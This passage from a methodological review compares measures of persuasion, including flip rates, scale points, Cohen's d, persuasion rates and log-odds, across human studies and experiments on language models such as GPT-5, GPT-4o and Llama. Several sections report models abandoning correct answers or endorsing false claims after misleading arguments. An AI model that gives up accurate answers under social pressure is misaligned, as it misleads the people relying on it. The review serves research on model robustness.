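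Huang and colleagues report a robustness score, which is 100 minus the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong within four messages. The table shows that percentage, calculated from their scores.

| Target | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0 | 57.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1 | 71.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
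| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1 | 95.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B's 54.7% on general knowledge happens to match GPT-5's flip rate in debates, but the two rates were measured under very different conditions. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagreed, whereas Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence and counted a change only when the model's first answer was right. Giving up a right answer to such a question is more worrying than changing sides on the street artists. However, GPT-4o's confidence doesn't show that the smaller models were also confident, and some of them may have answered correctly without being sure.

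The small Llama model made 82.5% of its changes right after the first message. But size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The larger Qwen model has about ten times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet it abandoned correct answers about twice as often on hate speech and somewhat more often on medicine.

Rewording the messages also had different effects on different models. More polite wording lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini on hate speech from 11.8% to 5.5%, but raised it on medical questions from 57.1% to 67.6%. It lowered the rate for the small Llama model on all three subjects. Changing the role assigned to the model could matter as much as changing the argument. When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to take a role with low self-esteem, the share of its general-knowledge answers that went wrong rose from 16.0% to 35.5%.

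The study also tested two defences. Asking models to state how confident they were made them give up their answers sooner. After training on examples of failed resistance, GPT-4o-mini kept 98.6% of its answers and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models still scored below 14%. Further training can therefore change a model's flip rate a great deal, even when its name stays the same.

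More capable models can also abandon correct answers under pressure. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. After sustained misleading arguments, the model answered only 27.32% of the questions correctly. This accuracy depends partly on how many questions GPT-4o got right beforehand, so it isn't a flip rate. Tan and colleagues also tested whether models accept valid corrections, because a model that never changed its answer would resist every misleading argument but also reject every valid correction.

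### Opinions and falsehoods

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion on 961 claims of opinion, mostly about public policy and ethics, with persuasion on 817 false answers to factual questions, using the same design for both. The target first rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5. The persuader then sent up to four messages in favour of the claim, and the target gave a new rating after each one. A prompt repeated the claim before the last rating. The researchers adjusted each change in rating for the target's starting point.

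In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B argued that cities should not require all police officers to wear body cameras. GPT-4o disagreed at first, answering that cameras bring transparency and that grants could cover the cost. It moved to neutral after two messages and supported the claim after four, saying that police departments need flexibility.

The most resistant models differed by subject. On false claims, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were over 50% more resistant than the next best of the five models in the main experiment. On opinions, GPT-4o was the most resistant after one message, but after four it had moved further than GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku moved furthest. The first two messages usually had the most influence, which fits the early shifts Geng and colleagues found.

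Some apparent persuasion turned out to be a misunderstanding. Claude 3 Haiku was assigned to convince Llama 3.3 70B that a watched pot of water never boils. When Llama objected, Claude retreated to the claim that waiting for a pot to boil makes time seem slower. Llama agreed and raised its rating until it reported complete support. When the final prompt repeated the original claim, Llama returned to complete opposition. Its view of boiling water had never changed, but a researcher who stopped before that prompt would have recorded a total reversal.

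Bozdag and colleagues checked how common such cases were by having GPT-4o judge what position the targets took in their final messages. Its judgement matched the target's own rating 95% of the time on opinions and 87% on false claims. Repeating the claim at the end therefore catches most of these misunderstandings. They are more of a problem with false claims, where persuaders are more likely to drift towards arguing for something true.

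### Deciding between two advocates

In most of these experiments, the target receives arguments for only one side or argues the other side itself, whereas a court hears both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study models as legal decision-makers, with two other models arguing opposite sides. They use 15 appeals on which the judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissenting opinion is evidence that competent lawyers can reach either conclusion.

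Suttle and Lillis have no correct answer to check the model's decision against, so they measure how much the decision depends on who is arguing. They keep the facts of a case fixed and give the model stronger or weaker arguments for each side. A lower score is not automatically better, because a model that decides the same way regardless of the arguments isn't giving the parties a fair hearing. The ideal is somewhere between that and always following the better advocate, which in effect lets the advocates decide the case.

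Suttle and Lillis also ran a version with a single advocate, and found that the number of sides affects how persuadable a model appears to be. A flip rate from one-sided persuasion is therefore a poor guide to how a model would answer when given both sides' arguments. They also expected a model's knowledge of the law to matter. Models have probably been trained on far more American law than Irish law, so they might give firmer answers in American cases and depend more on the advocates in Irish ones.

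### Whether newer models resist better

Some evidence suggests that models have become more resistant to persuasion. Bozdag and colleagues later added several models to their experiment, including OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. o4-mini was the hardest to persuade and the most effective persuader on both opinions and false claims. Suttle and Lillis cite research by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

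In other results, newer or larger models were easier to persuade. GPT-5 came out after o4-mini and can also reason before it answers, yet it had the highest flip rate of the four models that Geng and colleagues put through debates. The smaller Qwen model held on to correct answers better than the larger one. Different questions and opponents could explain some of this, and experiments that change the questions, the persuader and the model all at once can't establish a trend. Geng, Bozdag and Huang and their colleagues all tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show whether models released in 2026 are harder to persuade. To find out, researchers would need to test successive models from one company with the same questions and the same persuader.

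The table shows the most and least resistant models in each experiment. Even when the models get the same questions and number of messages, the highest rate can be several times the lowest, so no single percentage can represent language models in a comparison with people.

| Experiment | Items | Length | Metric | Most resistant | Least resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, debate | 30 moral dilemmas, 30 safety queries | 10 rounds | Flip rate | GPT-OSS-120B, 24.4% | GPT-5, 54.7% |
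| Geng and colleagues, persuasion with information | 30 moral dilemmas, 30 safety queries | 10 rounds | Flip rate | GPT-OSS-120B, 24.4% | GPT-5, 72.7% |
| Geng and colleagues, reading | 51 political questions | Up to 80,000 words | Flip rate | GPT-OSS-120B, 6.7% | Grok 4, 27.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, general knowledge | 420 yes-or-no questions | Up to 4 messages | Answers that went from right to wrong | GPT-4o-mini, 16.0% | Llama 3.2 3B, 95.7% |
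| Huang and colleagues, medical research | 368 yes-or-no questions | Up to 4 messages | Answers that went from right to wrong | GPT-4o-mini, 57.1% | Llama 3.2 3B, 98.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, hate speech | 448 yes-or-no questions | Up to 4 messages | Answers that went from right to wrong | GPT-4o-mini, 11.8% | Llama 3.2 3B, 95.3% |
| Bozdag and colleagues, opinions, first five models | 961 claims | Up to 4 messages | Change in agreement, adjusted for the starting point | GPT-4o-mini moved less than GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |

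## Putting the results on one scale

Some of the apparent gap between people and language models comes from the choice of measure. In the debates, Geng and colleagues recorded each model's position both as a choice between two opposing statements and as a rating from 0 to 100. GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7% of cases, and its ratings moved by 29.2 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice in 24.9% of cases, and its ratings moved by 19.1 points on average. GPT-5 changed its choice 2.2 times as often as Claude, but its ratings moved 1.5 times as far.

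Flip rates and rating shifts can rank models and persuasion techniques differently. DeepSeek V3.1 flipped far more often than Claude (44.4% against 24.9%), but its ratings moved slightly less (18.0 points against 19.1). When the persuader offered facts instead of holding a debate, GPT-5's flip rate was 18 percentage points higher, but its ratings moved only 0.2 points further. Appeals to values moved GPT-5's ratings the most, by 35.6 points, yet flipped fewer of its choices than any of the other four techniques.

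Most experiments on people report ratings, so the comparable figure for GPT-5 is 29.2 points. The 54.7% is comparable to the share of people who changed sides, which fewer of those experiments report.

### Five measures of one change

The simplest measure is the distance moved in scale points:

effect in scale points = mean rating with persuasion − mean rating without it

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated their human results this way. Geng and colleagues, who had no control group, gave each change from the initial rating a sign:

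direction-aligned change = s × (final rating − initial rating), where s = +1 if the initial rating is below 50 and −1 if it is above 50

A model that goes from 80 to 55 scores +25, and one that goes from 80 to 90 scores −10. (An initial rating of exactly 50 has no side, and the formula doesn't cover it.)

In the debates, the other model always started from the opposing view, so the closer human match for GPT-5's 29.2 points is the result for people who also disagreed at the start. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, those participants moved 15.2 points. The study's overall average of 9.4 points includes people who already agreed with the AI persuader.

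Ratings on other scales need converting first, by dividing the change by the width of the scale and multiplying by 100, so one step on a five-point scale becomes 25 points. The conversion can go wrong if the width is unclear. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports attitude changes of about 0.05 to 0.08 units and converts them to 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which implies a scale 2 units wide. But the possible changes ran from −1.33 to 2, and dividing by that whole range would give 1.5 to 2.4 points.

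The flip rate ignores distance and counts changes of side:

flip rate = cases in which the final choice differs from the initial one ÷ all cases

Researchers can estimate how often stances switch sides by counting how many ratings cross the midpoint of the scale. Geng and colleagues asked for a choice instead of a rating, and a model's choice may not match its rating.

Cohen's d, the usual standardised effect, divides the distance by the spread of the answers:

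d = (mean with persuasion − mean without it) ÷ standard deviation

Cohen's d has no units, so it can be used to compare results measured on different scales. When Hölbling and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders, nine of their twelve results came from five-point scales, two from 101-point scales and one from a yes-or-no outcome. None of the studies had reported a standardised effect, so the researchers calculated d from the published means, standard deviations and test statistics. They then applied a small correction for sample size, which turns d into Hedges' g.

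Economists often prefer the persuasion rate, the share of people not yet on the persuader's side whom the message wins over. It goes back to DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare research on consumers, voters and donors:

f = (y_T − y_C) ÷ (e_T − e_C) × 1 ÷ (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have done it without the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received the mailing and 80% would have voted without it, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

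A persuasion rate is only as accurate as the estimate of who received the message. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That corresponds to persuading 3 to 8% of non-Republican viewers if viewers are defined as people who recalled watching in the past week, or 11 to 28% if they are defined as people whose diaries show at least one full half-hour of watching.

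Conversation experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because nearly everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, so the formula simplifies to (y_T − y_C) ÷ (1 − y_C). In the experiment with paid quiz takers, human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 percentage points whether they argued for right or wrong answers. When they argued for wrong answers, they could change the 70.2% of answers that would otherwise have been right, which gives a persuasion rate of 11%. When they argued for right answers, they could change only the 29.8% that would otherwise have been wrong, which gives a rate of 26%.

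The formula also assumes that the message drives nobody away. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it. If a message wins over ten people and drives away five, the formula counts only five as persuaded, which understates the rate. When exposure is incomplete, the usual approximation can instead be too high, even exceeding 100%, and the published version of the paper warns that the common measure often overstates the true rate.

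A researcher can question the same model many times with and without an argument, whereas nobody can observe how the same voter would have voted both with and without a leaflet. Comparing the model's answers will show which questions, if any, the argument backfires on.

The last measure, the change in log-odds, is common in statistics:

change in log-odds = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the persuader's answer without and with persuasion. It counts a rise from 50% to 60% as about the same size as a rise from 90% to 93%. In the quiz, the human persuaders' effect comes to 0.35 when they argued for wrong answers and 0.41 when they argued for right ones, so the two directions look much more alike than they do as persuasion rates.

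### The same ten points in two targets

Suppose people rate a proposal at 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and an argument raises everyone's rating by 10 points. Suppose also that a researcher asks one model about the same proposal many times in separate conversations. The model's ratings average 45, with a standard deviation of 3, and the argument raises them by 10 points too.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the share above 50 depends on how many standard deviations separate the average from 50. Before the argument, the people's average is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations below 50, so 34% of them are above 50. Afterwards their average is 50, so half of them are above it. The model's average starts 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 standard deviations below 50, so only 5% of its ratings are above 50. After the argument, that share rises to 95%.

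| Measure | People | One model asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 40, then 50 | 45, then 55 |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 3 |
| Share above 50 | 34%, then 50% | 5%, then 95% |
| Scale points | 10 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 90% |
| Cohen's d | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion rate | 24% | 95% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.64 | 5.98 |

Only the first of the five measures gives the same result for the people and the model. The flip rate differs because it depends on how many ratings lie in the 10 points below the midpoint. About a sixth of the people and nearly all of the model's answers are in that range.

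How the model's flip rate compares with people's depends on where the model starts. If it had started at 30, the same argument would have moved it to 40 and changed almost none of its choices. Its flip rate would then be far below the 16% for people, while d would still be 3.3.

In this example, the change in log-odds behaves much like d rather than like an independent measure. It is about 1.6 times d for the people and 1.8 times d for the model. For the same shift in answers, both measures are larger when the answers cluster more tightly.

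### What the standard deviation contains

When each person answers once, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much people disagree about the proposal. A d of 0.4 therefore means that the argument moved people by two-fifths of the typical distance between one person's attitude and the average.

When a single model answers the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation used to calculate d reflects the randomness with which the model picks its words, rather than disagreement between people. The researcher can change that randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the standard deviation is close to zero and d can become very large, even if the argument moved the rating by only one point.

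A person's ratings also have some spread of this kind. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 rated their confidence in it before and after talking to a chatbot. In the control group, which did not debate the theory, the changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 5.77 points. If those changes were all noise, and each rating contributed equally, a single rating has a noise of about 4 points (5.77 ÷ √2). People remember what they answered a few minutes earlier, so their true noise may be larger. But 4 points is close to the 3 points assumed for the model, and much smaller than the 25-point spread between people. Dividing the 10-point shift by 4 points gives a d of about 2.5 for a person, against 3.3 for the model. Most of the gap between 0.4 and 3.3 therefore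 came from dividing by two different kinds of spread.

Even among human results, d can vary widely depending on which standard deviation is used. Ballot and colleagues report that the chatbot lowered belief by 7.88 points more than the control conversation, with d = 0.63, which matches a standard deviation pooled from the changes in both groups. The standard deviation of the changes was much larger among people who debated the theory (16.65 points) than in the control group (5.77). Using the first alone would give a d of 0.47, and using the second would give 1.37.

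Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, report the same d, 0.53, for three different drops in belief. Belief fell by 11.0 points in a sample of relatively inattentive survey takers, 9.1 among people who accepted almost every conspiracy theory on a list, and 5.8 among those who considered their theory extremely important to their outlook.

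The same problem arises with other statistics that compare an effect with random variation. Geng and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and Claude differed and reported partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to an effect by that variation plus the leftover noise. It runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the two models' ratings scored 1.00, and the difference in their behaviour scored 0.78 even though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The reported p-values fit an analysis with just three subjects, evidently the three repeated runs of the experiment. Three runs of the same model on the same questions barely differ, so almost any effect looks very large relative to the noise. The 1.00 is good evidence that GPT-5 and Claude differed on those questions, but it does not measure how far either model moved.

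### One person, a population or a set of questions

Whether 54.7% describes something like a stubborn or pliable individual depends on what we count a model as. The most natural choice is to treat each model as one person questioned many times. Repeating a question then gives a better estimate of that person's answer, just as weighing someone five times gives a better estimate of their weight. It doesn't add people to the sample, so an experiment on four models has four subjects even if it collects thousands of answers.

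The four models' ratings moved by 29.2, 19.1, 18.0 and 13.4 points in the debates, an average of 19.9. If these were four randomly chosen models, the 95% confidence interval for the average model would run from about 9 to 31 points. That range includes the 15.2-point shift among British adults who disagreed, and also a shift twice that size. The true uncertainty is greater, because Geng and colleagues picked well-known models and had them debate each other.

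Comparing flip rates also requires data that the human experiments don't provide. They usually try to persuade each participant once, about one subject. A model's flip rate covers dozens of questions, so the human equivalent would be the share of positions that one person gives up across dozens of arguments. Without such data, researchers can say how far people move on average but not how often a typical individual changes sides. If 27% of participants abandon a belief, that could mean that everyone would give up about a quarter of their beliefs, or that about a quarter of people would give up nearly all of theirs.

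A second possibility is to treat a model as a population, since models learn from text by millions of people and each run of a conversation is in a sense a new draw. But identical prompts usually produce similar answers, so the spread would be small and d would again be huge. Instructing the model to answer as different people, such as a nurse in Leeds or a farmer in Ohio, would widen the spread. The researcher would then decide how much the population disagrees by choosing the characters, and would be testing how well the model plays those people when someone argues with them. That may be worth knowing, but it would reveal little about the stance an ordinary user would encounter.

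The third option treats each question as the unit of analysis. This suits a claim about a particular model, such as how much of GPT-5's moral advice would stay the same after a debate. The uncertainty then depends on how much results vary between questions, and the researcher has to say which questions the sample represents. Geng and colleagues' analysis of the reading experiment is close to this approach, since it counts 2,184 results from four models, but it treats them as independent even though many share the same question or text. To compare people with models, a researcher could use the same questions for both and account for differences between questions as well as between individuals.

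The same average shift could have different consequences for people and for models, even when both results are expressed in scale points. If a company's model has one set of tendencies, an argument that works on it will probably work in many thousands of conversations, whereas an argument that works on one voter may fail on the next.

### Where the target starts

Starting position affects the measures in opposite ways. Targets with strong views have room to move a long way when someone argues against them, but they rarely change sides. Undecided targets do so more easily, though they have less room to move.

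*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) included only participants whose initial confidence was at least 50. After a short conversation with an AI, their belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, also reported as a decrease of 11.81%. The two figures imply that people started at about 85 on average. A 10-point drop left most of them well inside the believing half of the scale, so a low flip rate would not have shown that the argument had failed.

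The percentage is also easy to misread. The 11.81% decrease is relative to the starting belief, as is the figure of about 20% in the well-known claim that an AI conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 21.4% of its starting value among people who debated their theory, and by 16.8 points more than in the control group. The share of people who changed their minds is a separate measure, and it was 27.4%.

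Different ways of correcting for the available room can lead to different conclusions. GPT-5 shifted 7.2 percentage points after reading conservative texts and 1.4 after reading progressive ones, but it had less room to move in the progressive direction because only 21.6% of its answers were conservative to begin with. The persuasion rate is 9.2% of the progressive answers for conservative texts and 6.5% of the conservative answers for progressive texts, so by this measure room explains most of the difference. In log-odds, the shifts are 0.38 for conservative texts and 0.08 for progressive ones, so most of the difference remains.

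The persuasion rate assumes that all answers not yet on the persuader's side are equally easy to win over. Log-odds assume that answers are harder to shift in either direction when agreement is near 0% or 100%, so a change of the same size counts for more there than near 50%. Studies of advice use a third correction, weight of advice, which is the change in an answer divided by its initial distance from the adviser's answer.

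Costello and colleagues found that the effect of their conversations had a U-shaped relationship with people's initial belief, though this explained only about 0.2% of the variation. A single adjustment for how much room people had to move on the scale would not reproduce that pattern, so it is safer to compare people and models that started at similar points.

### People and models on the same two measures

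Two of the human experiments come close to Geng and colleagues' design, because everyone began on one side of the scale and the persuader argued against that side. Both also report how many people crossed the midpoint. Ballot and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was a person, which made the chatbot nearly twice as effective.

| Target | Scale points | Share that changed sides |
|---|---|---|
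| People debating a COVID-19 theory with a chatbot labelled as AI | 7.9 | 12% (under 1% in the control group) |
| People debating a COVID-19 theory with a chatbot labelled as human | 13.8 | 18% (under 1% in the control group) |
| People debating a conspiracy theory of their choice with an AI | 16.8 | 27.4% (2.4% in the control group) |
| GPT-OSS-120B in debate | 13.4 | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 in debate | 18.0 | 44.4% |
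| Claude Sonnet 4 in debate | 19.1 | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 in debate | 29.2 | 54.7% |

On both measures, Claude and GPT-OSS look much like the people in Costello and colleagues' study. GPT-5 moved 1.7 times as far as those people and changed sides twice as often. These gaps are far smaller than the one between 54.7% and an effect of zero. The comparisons are still rough because the topics differ and only the human results in scale points are adjusted for changes that would have happened anyway. Costello and colleagues' participants had also picked a theory they already believed, while the models debated questions that other models answered differently.

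No fixed ratio converts between scale points and flip rates. Across the four models and six kinds of conversation in Geng and colleagues' experiment, each scale point of movement corresponded to between 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points of flips. Converting a published flip rate into scale points requires knowing how far the initial ratings were from 50, which few papers report.

The two COVID-19 rows show that counting how many people changed sides can miss a difference in how far attitudes moved. The drop was 5.9 points larger with the human label than with the AI label, a statistically significant difference. In the same experiment, the shares of people who changed sides, 18% and 12%, did not differ significantly.

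### Which measures carry over

Scale points are the best unit for comparing people and models, because the formula doesn't include the spread of the answers. The comparison requires the same question and scale for both, similar starting positions, and a baseline for change without any argument. The baseline is especially important for direction-aligned change, because a rating that landed unusually far from 50 by chance tends to move back toward 50 when the researcher asks again, and the formula counts that as successful persuasion.

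They also depend on people and models using the numbers in a similar way. A model that answered only 20 or 80 would move 60 points each time it changed sides, while a hesitant person might move 15. GPT-5's results are compatible with large jumps of this kind. If the ratings behind its unchanged choices did not move at all, the ratings behind its changed choices moved by 53 points on average (29.2 ÷ 0.547). Publishing all the initial and final ratings, instead of only the averages, would make it possible to check this.

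The flip rate can describe what happened to both people's and models' answers, and for some purposes it is the right measure. A user who asks a model whether to report a colleague needs a yes or a no, and may not care whether the model's rating fell by 10 points or by 60. But using flip rates to compare how malleable people and models are requires asking both the same questions, matching how far their initial answers are from the midpoint, and counting how often answers change without any persuasion.

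The persuasion rate adds that last correction, so it improves on the flip rate when there is a control group. In Costello and colleagues' first study, it is (27.4 − 2.4) ÷ (100 − 2.4), or 26%. Geng and colleagues' debates have no control group, so their flip rates are only upper limits on the persuasion rate, 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude. The persuasion rate still depends on how close the targets start to the midpoint, as the worked example showed with 24% and 95%.

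Change in log-odds works best for one target and one question, where the probability of each answer has a clear meaning. For a model, researchers can estimate that probability from repeated runs. For people, they usually have only the share of a group that gave each answer, which depends on how much the group disagrees. Log-odds also become unstable when almost nobody gives one of the answers. For example, Ballot and colleagues estimate an effect of 3.22 for the chatbot labelled as AI, with a confidence interval from 1.65 to 6.11. That estimate is what one would expect if only one person in a control group of nearly 200 had crossed the midpoint, and it would have been about 2.5 if two had. The same problem arises when a model gives the same answer in every run, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

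Researchers should not use Cohen's d to compare people with a single model asked repeatedly. It could work for a large sample of models, each counted once, because the standard deviation would then describe differences between models much as it describes differences between people. Researchers could also divide both results by the same human standard deviation. In the worked example, this gives 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 for both the people and the model, which is the same comparison as in scale points, expressed in a different unit.

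## Change that happens without any persuasion

People and language models both change some of their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them. These changes can considerably inflate a before-and-after result. In one experiment, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when researchers showed it its earlier answers and asked it to reconsider. To know how much an argument contributed, researchers need a no-argument baseline, which is how often or how far answers change when they repeat the question without any persuasion.

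### What a control group removes

Suppose a model has to choose between two statements and picks one of them with probability p each time, regardless of what it picked before. The chance that two of its answers differ is

2p(1 − p)

A model that picks the same one of two statements 90% of the time will give different answers in 18% of cases when asked twice. This rate of change is 42% if the model picks the same statement 70% of the time, and 50% if it picks each statement equally often. The baseline is therefore highest on finely balanced questions, which are also the natural ones to choose for a debate.

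When there are only two options and the persuader always argues against the target's first answer, any change is a move to the persuader's side, even if the argument didn't cause it. The argument's effect is therefore the flip rate minus the baseline. If 50% of answers flip after the argument and 20% flip without any persuasion, the effect is 30 percentage points.

The subtraction is fair only if the two conditions differ in nothing but the argument. For this reason, Kalla and Broockman's canvassers read a placebo script to the control group. With a model, a researcher can repeat the question in a new conversation, with the earlier answer still in context, or after a neutral conversation as long as the persuasive one. Some experiments on models include controls, such as the control dialogues in PersuasionTrace and the neutral advice that Kumaran and colleagues gave.

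### Five copies of GPT-4o

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the baseline in a setting close to a debate. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The researchers kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, except for eight with missing data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, each in a separate call that included its first answer and an instruction to reconsider. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

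| What the copy saw besides its own answer | Answers changed, MMLU-Pro | Answers changed, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 51.1% |

Without the baseline in the first row, the other copies would seem to have changed about half of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, seeing the other copies' answers added only 9.9 percentage points to that baseline, and seeing their reasoning added another 3.7.

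The 9.9 points are a net figure. When the copies saw one another's answers, 2,436 answers changed, and 1,342 of these also changed when the copy reconsidered alone. The other 1,094, or 21% of all answers, changed only when the copy could see the others' answers. But 581 answers changed only when the copy reconsidered alone. In some of these cases, the copy may have kept its answer when it saw that others agreed with it. Some of the differences between the two conditions must also be chance.

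To isolate the influence of the other copies, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same after reconsideration. In 960 of these cases (29.3%), the copy switched to another copy's answer once it could see that answer. In another 487, it switched only after also seeing the reasoning. The 29.3% is a much better measure of influence than the raw 46.9%, but chance can still affect it. An answer that stayed the same in one reconsideration might have changed in a second, and might have matched another copy's answer by chance. The check can also miss some influence, because it excludes any answer that changed during reconsideration.

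When the copies reconsidered alone, the share of correct answers rose from 36.9% to 42.2%, so the changes were not all noise. Of these changes, 727 corrected a mistake, 452 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 744 replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers also took a majority vote of the five copies on each of the 4,900 questions. Its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.35% both when the copies read one another's reasoning and when they only reconsidered, so the small gain is not evidence of a benefit from debate.

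A model can't find a mistake in its answer to a moral dilemma in the same way, so the 37% may not carry over to opinions. For *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so that a change of answer wouldn't reflect how good the model is at solving problems. They found that making a model larger was not enough to make it more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

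### How much the baseline varies

Hao and colleagues ran the MMLU-Pro experiment on two other models, again using the questions on which each model's copies disagreed. The last column shows the share of answers that stayed the same on reconsideration but then changed to another copy's answer, calculated from the published counts for DeepSeek and Qwen.

| Model | Questions with disagreement, out of 4,900 | Answers changed on reconsidering alone | Stable answers that switched to another copy's |
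|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus changed 47.8% of its answers when it saw the other copies' answers and 74.1% when it reconsidered alone, so the effect of seeing the other answers was −26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model is very unstable when asked to reconsider, and that the other answers made it more stable. Without a control group, a researcher would have reported that the other copies caused the 47.8% of changes.

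These high rates apply to shaky answers. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which both GPT-4o and Qwen had answered correctly, then told each model that three anonymous participants favoured the same wrong answer and one favoured the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.1% of cases. Qwen, which had changed three-quarters of its answers in the earlier test, did so in only 2.9%.

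The baseline rate of change also depends on how the researcher asks again. On all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt showed its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. When GPT-4o answered the same question in separate calls without seeing an earlier answer, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. An experiment whose prompt ends with "please reconsider" therefore needs a control that ends the same way, or the measured effect of the argument will include the effect of those words.

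Temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, affected the baseline but had little effect on the influence of the other copies. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, the share of disputed GPQA-Diamond answers that GPT-4o changed when reconsidering alone rose from 39.2% to 47.3%. The share of stable answers that switched to another copy's answer fell only slightly, from 29.2% to 27.0%.

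### People in repeated surveys

People sometimes answer the same question differently from one survey to the next, and political scientists have argued about why since the 1960s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 35% of people switched sides between one interview and the next, two years later. If they had answered by tossing a coin, 50% would have switched.

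People's answers from 1956 and 1960 matched almost as well as answers given two years apart. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched much less well. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and picked an answer more or less at random. He called such answers non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people have fairly stable attitudes, and that their answers vary mostly because the questions are vague. The 35% fits either explanation. It would arise if 30% of people never changed sides and the other 70% had no attitude and picked a side at random each time, since half of 70% is 35%. It would also arise if everyone had an attitude and chose the side that matched it 77% of the time, since 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 is about 0.35.

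If measurement error is the cause, averaging several questions on the same subject should cancel much of it. Suppose the answers to one question have a correlation of r between two surveys, and that all the instability is random error. The average of k equally good questions should then have a correlation of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single question with a correlation of 0.4 looks unstable, but the average of ten such questions would have a correlation of 0.87. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) applied this idea to American surveys in *The Strength of Issues*. When they averaged many questions on a broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, people's preferences were far more stable than single answers suggested. *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, Ansolabehere's slides on the method, lists inattentive respondents, vague concepts and confusing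 wording as sources of error.

But averaging can hide the fact that someone who leans left on the economy as a whole may have no settled view on any particular policy. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found that people mainly held stable views on a policy when they knew which side each party took and agreed with their own party. On many issues, they estimated that only about 20 to 40% of Americans held stable views. Stability would probably not depend so heavily on political knowledge if poor questions were the main problem, although knowledgeable people may also be better at making sense of a vague question. By contrast, *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reports surprisingly stable preferences among both more and less politically sophisticated people in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

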